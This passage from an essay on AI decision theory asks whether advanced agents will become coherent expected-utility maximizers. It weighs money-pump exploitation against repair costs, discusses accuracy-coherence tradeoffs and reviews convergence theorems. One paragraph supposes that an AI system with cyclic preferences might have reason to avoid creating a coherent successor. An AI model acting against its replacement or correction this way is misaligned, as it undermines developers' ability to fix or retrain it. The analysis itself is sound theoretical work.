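A perfectly coherent agent, one that maximizes expected utility, would still be vulnerable to most of the ways people take advantage of one another. Fraudsters can deceive it, investors who know more can profit at its expense, and governments can coerce it with threats.

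Removing incoherence also takes effort. Developers could instead spend that effort on improving a system's financial reasoning, which might save the system more money. And exact expected utility maximization is computationally intractable for an agent that distinguishes enough possible states of the world.

Bales therefore thinks a weaker claim is more plausible, namely that advanced systems will come closer to coherence than they otherwise would, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. Many supporters of the original argument may never have meant more than this. One critic of Thornley's post wrote that a very powerful AI could easily be coherent except about one tiny matter that never comes up, and doubted that the people Thornley quotes would disagree.

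### What the conclusion predicts

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2018) objects that the conclusion is empty, because any behavior can be described as maximizing expected utility. For any agent, one can define a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent would do given the history so far, and 0 to anything else. The agent maximizes this function perfectly, even if it is a robot that only twitches.

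Bales shows that the same trick can explain away a money pump. The postcard collector can be described as most wanting card B at the first swap, card C at the second, and card A at the third, in which case it got what it wanted every time. Its payments count as a loss only if it cares about cards and money, and not about swapping for its own sake.

Bales proposes restricting the utility functions, perhaps to simple ones or to those that current training methods are likely to produce. Much of the prediction then comes from these restrictions instead of from coherence. Shah expects that an agent with an explicit utility function would usually pursue goals, but treats whether people will build goal-directed agents as a separate question. To estimate losses, we need to specify only one thing that the agent or its owner cares about, such as money.

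### When removing an incoherence pays

Shah mentions in passing that an agent might leave an incoherence alone because fixing it would not be worth it. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the loss the agent would avoid over its horizon is greater than what it would give up to remove the incoherence.

Let *λ* again be the average payment per trade in the pump, and *c* the exploiter's cost per trade. Let *n* count only the decisions that someone could exploit, and let *R* be the cost of the repair. A simple test is whether

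*n*(*λ* − *c*) > *R*.

The left side is the most an exploiter could earn after costs. If it is greater than *R*, the repair is worthwhile, because the agent's own loss, *nλ*, is at least as large as the exploiter's earnings. Once *c* reaches *λ*, the left side is zero or less, so the agent has no reason to pay for a repair.

Suppose *λ* is 1 cent, *c* is 0.4 cents, and the repair costs $20.

- One agent makes 10,000 decisions, all of them exploitable. The left side is $60, so the agent should make the repair. It would spend $20 to avoid losing $100.
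- Another agent makes 10,000 decisions, but only 100 of them are exploitable. The left side is 60 cents, so the agent should leave the incoherence alone. It would be spending $20 to avoid losing $1.

The test is slightly too strict. With 3,000 exploitable decisions, the exploiter could earn only $18, but the agent would lose $30, so the $20 repair would still save the agent money. The test also leaves out the harm incoherence does to ordinary decisions when there is no exploiter, which strengthens the case for repair.

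A developer can repair a model once for all its copies. If 1,000 copies each face 100 exploitable decisions, *n* is 100,000 and the left side is $600. The developer should then fix an inconsistency that would not be worth fixing for any single copy.

So some incoherence should remain even in very capable agents. It should be most common in choices that are rare or have tiny stakes, and in choices about goods that outsiders can't easily trade. It should also persist in large networks of related beliefs, where inconsistencies take a lot of work to fix. Longer horizons and more copies make it worthwhile to fix more of the incoherence, but not all of it.

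If an agent is inconsistent only about choices it rarely faces, that rarity protects it less when an exploiter chooses what to offer. A choice that normally comes up once a year could come up a thousand times in an hour if someone discovered that the agent is inconsistent about it.

The threat of exploitation pushes an agent towards the cheapest adequate protection, which isn't necessarily coherence. People in arbitrage experiments mostly stopped losing money after a few rounds, which keeps *n* small. An AI agent could limit its payments, keep a record of its trades or refuse to deal with strangers, and any of these might cost less than $20.

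### When coherence costs accuracy

The cost of a repair can include worse decisions. Thorstad, in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, argues that agents with limited time and computing power often have to choose between methods that are more coherent and methods that give better results. One example is a choice between three cars:

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
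| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

A buyer who always takes the cheapest car is coherent, but ends up with the one-star car. A more sensible buyer chooses the safer car when prices differ by less than $1,000. This buyer's preferences form a cycle, because they prefer A to B and B to C, but prefer C to A because C is $1,200 cheaper.

The inconsistency is large. If an exploiter could freely swap cars with this buyer, it could charge $999 to replace C with B and $999 to replace B with A, then pay the buyer $1,000 to take C back, making a profit of $998 per round. But people rarely buy cars, and nobody offers them such a series of swaps. Because *n* is close to zero, the buyer has no reason to give up the rule.

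Thorstad's claim seems to conflict with the fact that moving probabilities towards the nearest coherent set makes them more accurate under many measures. Thorstad replies that this result compares sets of probabilities, not the ways of thinking that produce them. To get more coherent probabilities, the agent has to change how it thinks, and the new way may be less accurate.

The argument relies mainly on examples, and Thorstad claims only that the trade-off is common. The tests by Paleka and colleagues are mixed evidence. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but correcting one forecaster's inconsistencies did not improve its accuracy.

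The trade-off also depends on how much effort thinking takes. A buyer who values each safety star at $500 could subtract $500 per star from each car's price. The adjusted prices are $17,000 for A, $17,350 for B and $17,300 for C, so the buyer chooses A. This method is coherent, uses all the information, and takes a few seconds with three cars. The trade-off matters more when there are too many options and features to weigh each time, and cheaper computing should make such cases rarer.

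When a coherent method does give worse results, a longer horizon may not make it worth adopting. Suppose the repair in the first example above makes each decision worse by a cent on average. Over 10,000 decisions, the agent avoids a loss of $100 but pays $20 for the repair and loses another $100 through worse decisions. Over a million decisions, it avoids a loss of $10,000 but loses the same amount through worse decisions, so after paying for the repair it is still $20 worse off.

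### Whether the agent has a reason to change

Katja Grace has asked why an incoherent agent should want to become more coherent. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will sell an apple for $1 and buy one back for $2. After 100 rounds, it has the same number of apples and $100 less. To anyone else, this looks like a loss, but the agent considered every trade fair. It could resolve the inconsistency by giving up one of its two exchange rates, but its preferences also imply that the lost money didn't matter.

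An AI system might have a reason to avoid creating a coherent successor. Bales imagines a system that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A coherent successor must lack at least one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C. It would then pay to replace C with A, which the original system would regard as paying to make things worse.

A commenter on Thornley's post suggests treating money pumps as a matter of engineering and survival rather than as a guide to which preferences an agent is allowed to have. An agent that keeps giving away money ends up with less of it, even if it sees nothing wrong with its preferences. Its developer will probably object to the losses, and can retrain or replace it. But developers who respond to losses have no reason to fix preferences that nobody has exploited, unless they expect someone to exploit them later.

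### Becoming nearly coherent without an exploiter

Some agents may approach coherence for a different reason. Border and Segal (1994), in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences*, studied agents that don't maximize expected utility but are dynamically consistent, which roughly means that they carry out their earlier plans. They used the economist Mark Machina's definition, which lets an agent's present choices depend on risks it faced earlier that did not materialize. They proved that if the agent's preferences are also differentiable (they respond smoothly to small changes in probabilities), those preferences come arbitrarily close to expected utility preferences after an event of low probability.

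For example, suppose an agent values a gamble at its average payoff minus half its variance. The agent will get nothing unless an event with probability *p* happens. If it happens, the agent can choose between gambles that pay $1 with different probabilities *q*. Being dynamically consistent, it ranks them as it would have done at the start, when each was part of a larger gamble that paid $1 with probability *pq*. The value of that larger gamble is

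*pq* − *pq*(1 − *pq*)/2 = *p*(*q*/2 + *pq*²/2).

For an agent that maximizes expected utility, the value would be proportional to *q*. The difference comes from the term *pq*²/2, which shrinks as *p* gets smaller. The table shows how this agent values a 50 percent chance of $1 after the event has happened.

| Probability of the event | Value of a 50 percent chance of $1, as a share of the value of a certain $1 |
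|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 percent |
| 0.1 | 47.7 percent |
| 0.01 | 49.8 percent |
| Expected utility, at any probability | 50 percent |

The theorem works for much the same reason that a smooth curve looks straight up close. After an unlikely event, the agent chooses between options that made up only a small part of its original prospects, so only a short stretch of the curve matters.

This could be important in long runs, because the exact sequence of events in a long run was usually very unlikely beforehand. An agent that meets Border and Segal's conditions should therefore act almost like an expected utility maximizer late in a run, even if it never meets an exploiter. But those conditions exclude many of the agents that lose money:

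- The postcard collector's offers don't fit any single ranking, while the agents in the theorem already rank all gambles consistently.
- The procrastinator is not dynamically consistent, because it keeps abandoning its plan to do the task the next day.
- An AI agent that forgets everything between sessions can't take account of the risks it faced earlier.

The theorem also puts no limit on how much money an agent might lose before its preferences get close to expected utility. In the example, the utility function the agent approaches depends on its average prospects at the start. Two copies of the agent that started with different prospects could therefore end up with different attitudes to the same gamble.

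Segal (1997), in *Dynamic consistency and reference points*, showed that an agent's preferences can be dynamically consistent and never converge to expected utility. In expected utility theory, all of an agent's indifference curves, which connect gambles it considers equally good, are straight. For dynamically consistent preferences, only one must be straight, and the others can have any shape.

Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, proved a more recent result that doesn't depend on unlikely events. If an agent's preferences nearly satisfy an axiom such as independence, their utility representation is close to a standard one, and how close depends on the size of the violation. This supports the weaker conclusion that a nearly coherent AI system would act approximately as if it maximized expected utility. But even if the approximation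 is good for each decision, the system can still lose a lot of money over a long run, because small overpayments can add up in proportion to the number of trades.
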